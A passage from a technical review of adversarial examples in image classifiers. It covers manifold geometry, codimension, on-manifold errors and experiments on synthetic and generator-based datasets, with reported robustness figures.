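The comparisons above use networks from 2018 and 2020, and classifiers have improved since then. The table gives the best robust accuracies on the four RobustBench rankings. The first row is from RobustBench, and Bunzel compiled the other rows in July 2026.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
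| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The last three entries all use MeanSparse, so their scores may be slightly too high. On the first ranking, this design lost about two points when an attack was adapted to it. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

The formula of Zhang and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much robust accuracy could still improve. The best CIFAR-10 classifier under the L2 budget mislabels 4.49% of clean images. If CIFAR-10 classes had an L of about 15, like the ten ImageNet classes at the same resolution, the formula would limit robust accuracy to about 95% at a distance of 0.5. The classifier's actual robust accuracy is 87.28%.

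## Why the smallest perturbations tend to leave the manifold

Fawzi and colleagues found that much smaller perturbations could change an image's predicted label when their attack was not limited to images the generator can produce. A common explanation is that an image of 3,072 numbers can be changed in 3,072 perpendicular directions, but natural images vary along perhaps a few dozen of them, and the training data give no information about the rest.

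### Codimension

Codimension is the number of input dimensions minus the number of manifold dimensions. A circle has codimension 1 in a plane and 3,071 in a space of 3,072 dimensions. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) model each class as a separate manifold. They call a classifier robust if it correctly labels every point within a distance ε of each manifold. Those points form a tube with as many dimensions as the input space, even when the manifold is a curve.

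A rough calculation shows how the extra dimensions allow smaller perturbations. Suppose a classifier changes its label once its score falls by m, and the score has the same slope s in each of D perpendicular directions. Moving in one direction takes a distance of m/s, but spreading the move equally over all D directions takes only m/(s√D), because the combined slope is s√D. An attacker restricted to a d-dimensional manifold needs m/(s√d), which is √(D/d) times as far. With D = 3,072 and d = 30, the unrestricted attacker's perturbation is about ten times smaller.

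Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the effect on two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, so the best possible boundary is 1 unit from each. They sampled 1,000 points per circle, trained networks in the ordinary way and attacked them with gradient steps under the L2 norm. Robustness fell steadily as they added empty dimensions, even though the samples covered the circles just as densely.

Empty dimensions help an attacker only if the classifier's output depends on them. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, withstood the same adversarial examples at every codimension. Moving a point by u along an empty dimension adds u² to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest one doesn't change. On MNIST, a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on examples that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%, but an attack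 designed for such classifiers fooled it.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between each perturbation and the directions perpendicular to the circles. The angle was below 10 degrees for 88% of perturbations at codimension 1 and for 93% at codimension 500. Only the first figure is informative, because in 501 dimensions nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a curve. More than 99.9% of random directions there are within 10 degrees of perpendicular, compared with 11% in a plane.

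High codimension also limits what adversarial training can guarantee. Adversarial training teaches the network the right label in a ball around each training point, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the share of the tube that these balls fill approaches zero as the codimension grows. One of their datasets consists of two parallel flat squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart, with 450 training points. Balls of radius 1 around those points cover both squares, but by their formula the balls fill at most about 3.5% of the surrounding tube at codimension 100 and 0.7% at codimension 500. A network could still generalise correctly to the rest of the tube, but after adversarial training with a radius of 1, theirs had adversarial examples at distances less than 1, and these distances shrank as codimension rose. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points helped, but the network was still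 less robust than nearest neighbours on 450.

### The trade-off between norms

The most robust boundary under one norm can be fragile under another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for two concentric spheres, each its own class. Under L2, the best boundary is the sphere halfway between them. Under L∞, a ball is a cube, so one can find a point on the best boundary by growing a cube outwards from the top of the inner sphere until its corners touch the outer one. The cube's centre is then equally far from both spheres under L∞. In many dimensions, a cube's corners are much farther from its centre than its faces are, so the cube is still small when its corners touch the outer sphere, and its centre is close to the inner sphere.

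With radii 1 and 3 in 3,072 dimensions, the centre is 0.05 from the inner sphere. An L2 perturbation of 0.05 can therefore cross the L∞-optimal boundary at that point, whereas crossing the L2-optimal boundary takes a perturbation of at least 1. The ratio of these two distances shrinks roughly as 1/√D, where D is the number of input dimensions. Because the spheres have codimension 1, the trade-off comes from D and not from the codimension.

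### Why a trained network responds to empty directions

The nearest-neighbour result leaves open why neural networks react to directions in which the data never vary. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved a case where ordinary training produces this reaction. Each input in their model has the form

input = M · signal + cluster shift + noise

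The signal is a list of d numbers, and M maps it into D dimensions without changing lengths. The data form k clusters, each with one of two labels. All points in a cluster share one random shift, which has variance τ² in each of the D dimensions. The proof assumes that the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other, that the spread and noise within clusters are small, and that τ² is at most of order d/D.

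The classifier is a two-layer network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Gradient descent trains it to convergence on unaltered inputs, and each neuron's weights are then a weighted sum of training inputs. The signals contribute nothing to the weights outside the manifold's d directions, but the cluster shifts do. All points in a cluster share the same shift, so during training the weights in these outside directions only add a constant to a neuron's input. An attacker can change that constant by moving the input along those weights.

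Haldar and colleagues show that, with high probability, perturbations no larger than the following change the label. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Direction of the perturbation | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| On the manifold | √(d/k) | √d |
| Off the manifold | d / (τ√(k(D − d))) | d√(log(D − d)) / (τ(D − d)) |

If τ² = d/D, the off-manifold L∞ bound shrinks roughly as √(log D / D). Increasing D from 10,000 to a million, with d fixed, cuts this bound about eightfold, while the on-manifold L∞ bound stays the same. In L2, however, the off-manifold bound settles at about √(d/k), the same as the on-manifold one. The theorem therefore supports the geometric explanation much better for L∞ perturbations than for L2. All four entries are upper bounds, so comparing them cannot prove that one kind of perturbation is smaller than the other.

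The conditions are also hard to meet. Even with two clusters, they require τ²(D − d) to exceed roughly 2,900. Since τ² is at most on the order of d/D, the manifold would apparently need thousands of dimensions. Haldar and colleagues estimate that the CIFAR-10 manifold has between 9 and 32, depending on the method.

To test the idea on real images, they added grey borders to MNIST digits, which adds input dimensions without adding information, and trained a new network for each border width. Wider borders made the networks easier to attack, and the L2 change needed to fool them levelled off, as the theorem predicts. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated dimension of the data stayed near 30 while the input grew from 12,288 numbers to 307,200, and networks at higher resolution were more vulnerable under L∞. However, the same L∞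 budget allows an L2 change five times longer at 320 pixels than at 64, which favours the attacker at high resolution. The L2 distances that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured grew with resolution.

Earlier attempts to make networks robust by removing unused dimensions with principal component analysis failed, which suggests that those dimensions are not the whole cause of adversarial vulnerability. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) attribute the vulnerability to slow training. In their example, wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so a perfect classifier also needs a feature that varies little, such as the presence of a beak. Gradient descent has to take small steps to remain stable along the high-variance direction, and in their model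 the number of steps it needs to learn the low-variance direction grows with the ratio of the two variances. The training loss becomes small before the network learns that direction, so training seems to have finished.

If this is right, ordinary training should eventually make networks robust. After 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, a network trained without any adversarial examples kept about 60% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, where such networks normally score close to zero. PGD may overstate this robustness, because when the training loss is almost zero, its gradient can become too small for PGD to follow, and the attack then fails on a network that is still vulnerable. AutoAttack would be a stronger test because it includes an attack that uses no gradients.

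### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how such a boundary could form during training. They picture the images as points on a flat sheet at mid-height in a room, with cats and dogs mixed together across it. In their model, the boundary first moves close to the whole sheet, a phase they call clinging. It then separates the classes by bending slightly below the sheet at one and slightly above it at the other, which they call dimpling, rather than by forming the vertical walls one might expect.

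The dimples can be shallow if the network's score changes steeply with height. If the score has to differ by 1 between the sheet and the boundary, and changes by 100 per unit of height, a dimple 0.01 deep is enough. An attacker then has to move an image only slightly more than 0.01 up or down to change its label. This move is unrelated to the direction from cats to dogs, so the perturbation looks like noise rather than a dog.

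Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on points that lie on a line in a plane or on a sheet in three dimensions. They couldn't plot the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network, so they tracked the average distance from test images to it. The distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the dimpled manifold model, but it doesn't show that the boundary runs parallel to the manifold.

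In this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, which increases the perpendicular distance to the boundary but hardly changes the distance along the sheet. This matches what Fawzi and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

The model may also explain a strange result of Ilyas and colleagues (2019). They altered each training image so that a network mislabelled it, then trained a new network on only the altered images with the wrong labels. The new network classified many ordinary test images correctly. In the dimpled model, every altered cat sits just below the sheet with the label "dog", and every altered dog sits just above it with the label "cat". The new boundary has to pass between each altered image and the sheet, so the original images end up on the correct side of it.

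### Splitting perturbations with an autoencoder

Shamir and colleagues tested the model on real images by training an autoencoder to approximate the manifold. They encoded a test image, changed each latent number slightly in turn and decoded the results. The differences between the decoded images span a flat space, which they used as the on-manifold directions. They split L2 PGD perturbations into a part inside this space and a part perpendicular to it, and also ran PGD with every step confined to one or the other.

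| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent numbers / input numbers | 16 / 784 | 128 / 3,072 | 3,584 / 150,528 |
| Length of the perturbation ÷ length of its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random direction | 7 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Share of the score change due to the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Average L2 distance, any direction | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
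| On-manifold distance, as a multiple of that | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Off-manifold distance, as a multiple of that | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

An attacker who avoids the manifold directions needs a perturbation almost as small as an unrestricted attacker does, while one who stays within them needs a perturbation about four to six times as large. The on-manifold parts of the perturbations were also easier to interpret. One opened the loops of an 8 to make it look like a 2, and another turned a plane's surroundings blue, like the sea under a ship. On ImageNet the changes were too small to see.

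These numbers are close to what counting dimensions alone would predict. If a classifier is nearly linear around an image, the on-manifold distance should be the unconstrained distance times the ratio in the table's second row, and the on-manifold part should produce a share of the score change equal to 1 divided by the square of that ratio. This gives distance ratios of 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 and shares of 7%, 3% and 3%, all near the measured values. So the experiment essentially measured one quantity, the fraction of the gradient that lies along the manifold. This fraction is about what a random direction would have on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and larger on MNIST, so the experiment provides little evidence for the unusually steep perpendicular slopes that the dimpled model requires.

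The CIFAR-10 measurements of Fawzi and colleagues fit that claim better. With 100 latent variables, counting dimensions predicts that the in-distribution distance will be 5.5 times the unconstrained distance, but they measured ratios of 21 and 30 for ordinary networks. Two of their three SVHN networks had ratios below 5.5, so the effect isn't general.

The autoencoder is also a crude substitute for the manifold. Shamir and colleagues trained it only on planes and cars for CIFAR-10, and only on goldfish and white sharks for ImageNet. The average L2 distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet. The flat space therefore describes the area around the reconstruction, which on ImageNet is about 260 times farther from the photograph than the adversarial example is. The mean squared errors they report imply smaller distances, but the ImageNet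 reconstruction would still be about 26 times farther away. The flat space for ImageNet also has 3,584 directions, far more than the 30 or so that Haldar and colleagues estimated for dogs and churches, so many of them probably lead off the real manifold.

### Class regions that fill the input space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the classifier's regions instead of the data. The region for each class contains all images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sample this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then use the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², to measure how many dimensions the samples occupy, where the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples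 vary along one direction and D if they vary equally along all D directions.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the regions had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072, while natural images of one class had about 10. A second measure of dimension, which uses distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network's regions and about 20 for the natural images. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the regions had over 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

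Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions must pass close to every image, so every image has a neighbour that the network confidently assigns to any chosen class. They illustrate this with an m-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The average squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

(D − m)/6 + max(0, √(m/6) − R)²

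Here R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The mean squared difference between two random pixel values is 1/6, so each dimension missing from the ellipsoid adds 1/6 to the squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's m dimensions, a random image is about √(m/6) from the centre, and only the part of that distance beyond R contributes. For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

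The formula gets the direction of the effect right but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, but Shamir and colleagues needed only 0.30 to fool a CIFAR-10 network. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' experiments on seed photographs give more direct evidence that every class is nearby. At 400×400 pixels, forcing a chosen wrong label took only about 1.5 times the L2 change needed to cause any wrong label, compared with almost twice at 64×64.

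To test their hypothesis, Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. In networks with higher robust accuracy, the regions had fewer dimensions and were farther from noise images. Distances from natural images were slightly smaller but followed the same pattern. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions. Some samples from their lowest-dimensional regions, which had a participation ratio of 80 to 140, were recognisable to people as a deer, a dog or a horse, while others looked like noise.

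The two predictions are not independent, because the same search produces both the dimension and the distance. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If the search has to change a noise image only slightly to reach 90% confidence, the samples are still almost pure noise, and the measured dimension will be close to that figure. A high dimension is then largely a result of the region being near random noise. The 90% threshold also makes the comparison between robust and ordinary networks uneven. Robust networks typically have 60% to 70% confidence on images they classify correctly, so the search has to push their confidence well above its normal range, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%.

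A correlation across networks can show that the dimension of the regions is a useful indicator of robustness among networks like these 18, but not that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. Adversarial training changes many properties at once, and none of the networks was trained specifically to change the dimension. An earlier study with two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found a correlation of the opposite sign. The researchers searched random flat slices of the input space for images that a network assigns to a class, adding dimensions to the slice until the search succeeded. If 40 dimensions are enough, for example, the region has about 3,032 dimensions. They too found regions of over 3,000 dimensions on CIFAR-10, but the networks with higher-dimensional regions were more accurate and more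 robust to random noise, blur and similar corruptions. Both results can hold, because the sign depends on the networks and on whether robustness is measured against corruptions or attacks.

### Errors that stay on the manifold

Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, and codimension cannot explain those. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell discuss an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, who trained networks to separate two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The spheres had codimension 1, so only one direction led off the manifold at each point, but the networks still had adversarial examples on the spheres. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute these errors to too few training points for spheres of that dimension. Stutz and colleagues also found on-manifold errors in images, as Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge.

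In the calculation with equal slopes, the on-manifold distance m/(s√d) does not depend on D. Adding empty dimensions makes the smallest adversarial perturbation smaller but does not change the smallest on-manifold one, so a classifier that ignored every empty dimension would still be vulnerable to on-manifold perturbations. The Gaussian bounds on latent robustness also apply to such a classifier, whatever the codimension.

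## Experiments on data whose manifold is known

Nobody has an exact description of the manifold of photographs. When a search with a learned generator finds an image that fools a classifier, the image may be one that no camera would produce, and the misclassification may be due to a flaw in the generator. Researchers have therefore built datasets from a formula or a program, so that they can tell whether an input lies on the manifold. For some of these datasets, a program can also compute the true label of every input.

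### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used a simple dataset whose manifold is known. Each input is a list of n numbers giving a random point on one of two spheres centered at the origin, with radius 1 for one class and 1.3 for the other, so the point's distance from the origin determines its true label.

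"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) describes a network with two hidden layers trained to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network classified 20 million new points without a mistake. The search for errors on the manifold used PGD and rescaled the point to its original length after every step, which kept it on its sphere and so preserved its true label. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error found was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors, although some may still exist.

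A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close to every point. It squares its hidden values, so its boundary is an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1

Here z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. If α₁ were 1.2, the network would mislabel the point on the inner sphere whose whole length lies along z₁. But a random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the sum is close to the average of the α values, and the network labels the point correctly as long as that average is in range. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the 500 values were out of range, yet the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. An attacker can cause an error by shifting a point's length towards the coordinates whose α values are out of range.

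With 50 million training points, this network learned a perfect boundary. But when Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect boundary whose loss could still be reduced, errors appeared within 1,000 steps. Training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss.

They also proved a limit for every classifier on this dataset, using a version of the isoperimetric inequality for spheres. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

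Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

For a given error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap around one pole. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% limits this distance to 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million limits it to 0.23. Doubling the 0.10 limit requires cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. For every network that made enough errors for them to measure its error rate, the distance they found was close to this limit. These networks therefore could not become much more robust on the sphere without making fewer errors.

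Each sphere has a codimension of only 1, unlike the manifold of images. The best boundary is halfway between the spheres, so even against a perfect classifier, an attacker who leaves the sphere has to move only 0.15 to cross it, which is almost as far as the 0.18 found on the sphere. The n in the theorem is essentially the dimension of the manifold. For a sphere of 30 dimensions, which is closer to the estimates for natural images, a 1% error rate allows an average distance of about 0.42. The theorem is therefore much less restrictive if the manifold of images has only a few dozen dimensions.

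### Transformed letters

Stutz and colleagues built the FONTS dataset from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. They made 112 variants of each letter in each typeface, which gave 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. Six numbers control each variant: two shifts, two shears, a scale and a rotation. An attack may change these six numbers but not the letter or the typeface, so the true label stays the same.

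They trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 of these images and first attacked them with ordinary PGD in pixel space, with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The nearest image on the manifold to an adversarial example was almost always the original, so the example's distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. The perturbation was therefore almost perpendicular to the manifold.

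This result shows that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but the angle is not surprising, because the manifold has only six dimensions while the image has 784 pixels. A random perturbation would also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold, and removing the part along the manifold would leave 99.6% of its length.

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the right angle. If a well-trained network has almost the same low loss at every nearby image on the manifold, small steps along the manifold can hardly raise the loss, so the gradient must point away from the manifold. This assumption fails near any on-manifold error, because the loss has to rise on the way to that error.

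They then ran latent PGD, allowing each latent number to change by at most 0.3. The attack found on-manifold errors, but these were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The altered letters were shifted, tilted or stretched versions of the originals, without the noise patterns of the pixel attack.

As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of the latent attack fell, but the success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed. More training images therefore helped the networks mainly on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues conclude that accuracy and ordinary robustness need not conflict, because the networks became more accurate with more data without becoming easier to attack. This conclusion applies to a fixed network design and training method, and they note that changing either can change both accuracy and robustness.

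They also tested on-manifold adversarial training, in which the latent attack finds a difficult variant of each training image and the network trains on that variant:

minimise over the network's weights: the sum over training images of max loss(f(g(z + ζ)), y), with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

On FONTS, on-manifold adversarial training lowered the test error substantially, especially with few training images, but did not change robustness against pixel attacks. Ordinary adversarial training made the networks more robust to pixel attacks but less accurate, and they needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues suggest that these networks had to learn about noise patterns off the manifold as well as the letters.

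### The same tests with learned manifolds

Stutz and colleagues repeated the tests on three datasets whose manifolds are unknown. EMNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the networks sorted into men and women. For each class, the researchers trained a VAE with a GAN-style network that judged whether the VAE's images looked real.

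| Dataset | Manifold | Link between test error and latent attack success | Gain in accuracy from on-manifold training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FONTS | Exact | Strong | Large, especially with few images |
| EMNIST | Learned | Strong | Smaller but still significant |
| Fashion-MNIST | Learned | Weaker | Mostly gone |
| CelebA | Learned, with visible flaws | Present, but most attacked faces look unrealistic | Mostly gone |

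Stutz and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the generators. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, they argue that the generated images differ too much from the real images the network misclassifies. Two further experiments support this explanation. On FONTS, a learned generator gave nearly the same benefit as the exact program, so learning the manifold does little harm when the generator is good. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, replacing the learned generator with the six known transformations restored the gain in accuracy.

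The distance from an adversarial example to a learned manifold also can't be measured exactly. On EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold by the flat space through the image and its 50 nearest neighbours, and again found that the distance was about the length of the perturbation. As on FONTS, a random perturbation would give nearly the same result, because removing its component along 50 of the 784 directions would leave about 97% of its length.

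The success rate of a latent attack also depends heavily on how far it may move the latent code. *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, reports two L2 attacks on the latent code. One had a fixed budget of 0.3 and succeeded at most about 3% of the time on EMNIST. The other, by Carlini and Wagner, penalises the length of the change but sets no fixed limit, and it succeeded on roughly half of the digits or more. Both attacks searched the same learned manifold, so a claim that on-manifold errors are rare means little unless it gives the budget.

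Stutz and colleagues also tried a single generator for all classes. They reduced the latent budget to 0.1 to keep the true label from changing, but some attacked digits still turned into other digits. Networks trained on these images were slightly less accurate than normally trained networks.

### Curves whose true label a program computes

The spheres and the letters are both artificial in that each class has its own separate manifold. Kindermans and Staats point out that this is often untrue of real data, where a 7 may look exactly like a 1. With separate manifolds, a path along the manifold never crosses from one true class to another, so one cannot measure how close an error is to the true boundary between classes.

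Their curve images avoid this problem. In the main version, a latent code of 1,200 numbers defines a curve as a sum of 300 sine waves. A program computes 100 points on the curve, joins them with straight lines and checks whether any of the lines cross, which determines the true label. It then draws the points as a 60 by 60 pixel image. Gradients can pass through the whole process except the crossing check, so PGD can modify the code directly.

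They trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on 66 million different images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet contains. It reached 98.75% accuracy, compared with 89.35% when trained on about 33,000 images. The most damaging latent attack, described earlier, lowered the accuracy to 94.8%. A pixel attack with an L2 budget of 0.15, which makes changes that are very hard to see, lowered it to 12.86%.

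The true labels often changed during latent attacks. To estimate how far each image was from the true boundary, Kindermans and Staats attacked its code using a network trained on a different family of curves, and recorded the smallest budget that changed the computed true label. Even the smallest budget tested, 0.01875, changed the true label of about 6% of ordinary test images. The classifier was wrong on 5.2% of the attacked images at the most damaging budget, 0.075, which is less than the share of images whose true label could change.

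Among the test images that the classifier mislabelled without any attack, 53% were within 0.01875 of the true boundary. The errors found by the latent attack were also closer to the boundary than typical images, but not as close as the ordinary errors. In many of these images the crossing is hard to see, so Kindermans and Staats call such errors excusable. They judged this by inspecting examples themselves and did not test human subjects. The pixel attack caused errors on easy and difficult images alike.

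The latent attack probably missed some errors. PGD pushes the classifier's prediction away from the original label, so with a large budget it may carry the curve past the true boundary, where the new prediction is correct. An attack that stopped at the first mistake could catch errors that are gone by the final image. Counting an image as an error if the classifier got it wrong at any of the nine budgets would also give an accuracy below 94.8%, unless the classifier got the same images wrong at every budget.

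Kindermans and Staats also trained a network on images with added random noise, which they describe as inflating the manifold. The noise had an average L2 length of 4.8, compared with 0.15 for the pixel attack. The new network kept 92.84% accuracy under that attack. This supports the view that the original network failed because it had learned nothing about images just off the manifold.

Noise was a weaker defence at higher resolution. At 120 by 120 pixels, an attack with the same average change per pixel, which has an L2 length of 0.30, lowered the accuracy of the noise-trained network to 88.52%. Errors on the manifold became even rarer. A network trained without noise on the larger images still had 98.62% accuracy under the most damaging latent attack.

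### Rendered objects

On-manifold errors are much more common in a harder task. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered about half a million images of 3D models from 11 categories. Ten numbers set the camera's position, direction, rotation and field of view, and eleven more describe each light. Madan and colleagues drew these numbers at random from known ranges, so they could check whether the training process could have produced an altered scene.

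The search, which did not use gradients, tried variations of the camera settings, kept the ones that misled the network most and drew new variations around them. For 71% of the images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, it found a nearby image that the network got wrong, with an average change of only 1.83% of the camera's range. Changes to the lighting led to errors for 42% of the images, with an average change of 6.52%. Three transformer networks were easier to fool, with errors for about 85% of images after even smaller camera changes.

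These errors are harder to excuse than those on the curves. A slight camera movement does not change an object's true label, and there is usually no class boundary nearby. Madan and colleagues nevertheless see their results as evidence that adversarial examples arise because most images lie close to a true class boundary. Their data on objects do not show this, and they acknowledge that the boundary between two object categories is hard to define.

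The networks were also not very accurate. The ResNet-18 correctly classified 75% of new images of the objects it was trained on, and the other networks between 58% and 82%. When a network misclassifies a quarter of all views, it is not surprising that most of the views it classifies correctly have a misclassified one nearby. The curve classifier misclassified only 1.25% of unattacked images, and was trained on over a hundred times as many images.

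### On-manifold errors as generalisation errors

Because on-manifold adversarial examples could have come up in an ordinary test, Stutz and colleagues argue from their experiments that robustness to them is "essentially generalization", the ability to classify new examples correctly.

In one sense this must be true. A network's scores change continuously with its input, so if it confidently mislabels one image on the manifold, it also mislabels the images in a small region around it. A random test image has some chance, however small, of landing in this region, so a classifier with an error rate of exactly zero has no such errors. The claim also explains why more training images made the latent attack less successful on FONTS, and why training on images found by the latent attack improved accuracy, since these were difficult examples of the same task. The claim does not cover errors off the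 manifold, where ordinary test images never fall.

The claim doesn't determine how close the errors are to a typical image. Suppose a class has a standard Gaussian code of ten numbers, and the classifier is wrong on 1% of codes. If the errors fill one half-space, the average code is about 2.33 away from them, three quarters of the length of a typical code. But if the errors form thin parallel sheets, each 0.001 thick and 0.1 apart, no code is more than 0.05 from an error. Both classifiers would score 99% on a random test, but a latent attack with an L2 budget of 0.3 would fool the second on every image and the first on only about 1%.

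For a given error rate, the isoperimetric inequality only sets a maximum distance to the nearest error. As the dimension grows, that maximum becomes a smaller fraction of a typical input's length, which is why the sphere networks were vulnerable near every point, even when their error rates were too small to measure.

Gilmer and colleagues found evidence of the same gap on real digits, measuring pixel distances in any direction. They considered a hypothetical classifier that is wrong on every image beyond a certain point along the direction in which MNIST varies most. About 1% of digits lie in this error region, and the average distance from a digit to it is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. A similar error region along a direction in which the digits hardly vary contained only 0.01% of them, but the average distance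 to it was just 0.084.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) studies the share of the data within a given distance of the classifier's boundary as a quantity in its own right.

An experiment by Madan and colleagues suggests that the arrangement of errors can depend on chance. Their simplest dataset has two classes, each spread evenly through its own cube, which a decision tree can separate. Their networks had over 99% accuracy on new points, but a search found errors inside the cube near almost every correctly classified point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of training points needed for robustness almost 100-fold, and with 500 dimensions 10 million points were not enough. The average distance to the nearest error increased as they added training data.

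Madan and colleagues then retrained a robust network, originally trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, with one change at a time. The search succeeded from only 8% of the starting points when they drew new training points, but from 99% when they used different random initial weights. They required only that each network exceed 99% accuracy, so the exact error rates may have differed, but the usual test score did not indicate how often the search would succeed.

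## Experiments with learned generators

For photographs, researchers use a trained generator's outputs in place of a known manifold.

### Photographs projected onto a generator's outputs

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, made a version of ImageNet whose manifold they knew exactly. They trained a StyleGAN, a type of GAN that produces realistic images, on 69,480 photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories and kept another 7,200 for testing. For each photograph, they searched for the code whose image came closest, measured by LPIPS plus the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), and replaced the photograph with that image. The resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, contains only images that the generator can produce, each with a known code.

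StyleGAN's mapping network turns a Gaussian code into a style code, and its synthesis network turns the style code into an image. Lin and colleagues searched among style codes. Their preprint describes ordinary ones, while the conference version uses extended codes, which give each layer of the synthesis network its own style code. Style codes do not follow a fixed Gaussian, so there is no prior for judging whether a code is typical or a step is small. Extended codes also allow combinations that the mapping network never produces. The manifold is exact in the sense that it contains every image in the dataset, but it may also contain unrealistic images.

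Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on these images in four ways: normally, against pixel attacks, against latent attacks, and against both. The perturbations had a maximum L∞ norm of 4/255 in pixels and 0.02 in the style code. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* repeats the comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with class-conditional VAEs. Its ImageNet figures come from Lin and colleagues, so they are not an independent test.

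| Dataset | Training | Accuracy without attack | Under pixel PGD | Under latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-Manifold ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| | Against pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| | Against latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| | Against both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| | Against pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
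| | Against latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| | Against both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| | Against pixel attacks | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| | Against latent attacks | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| | Against both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |

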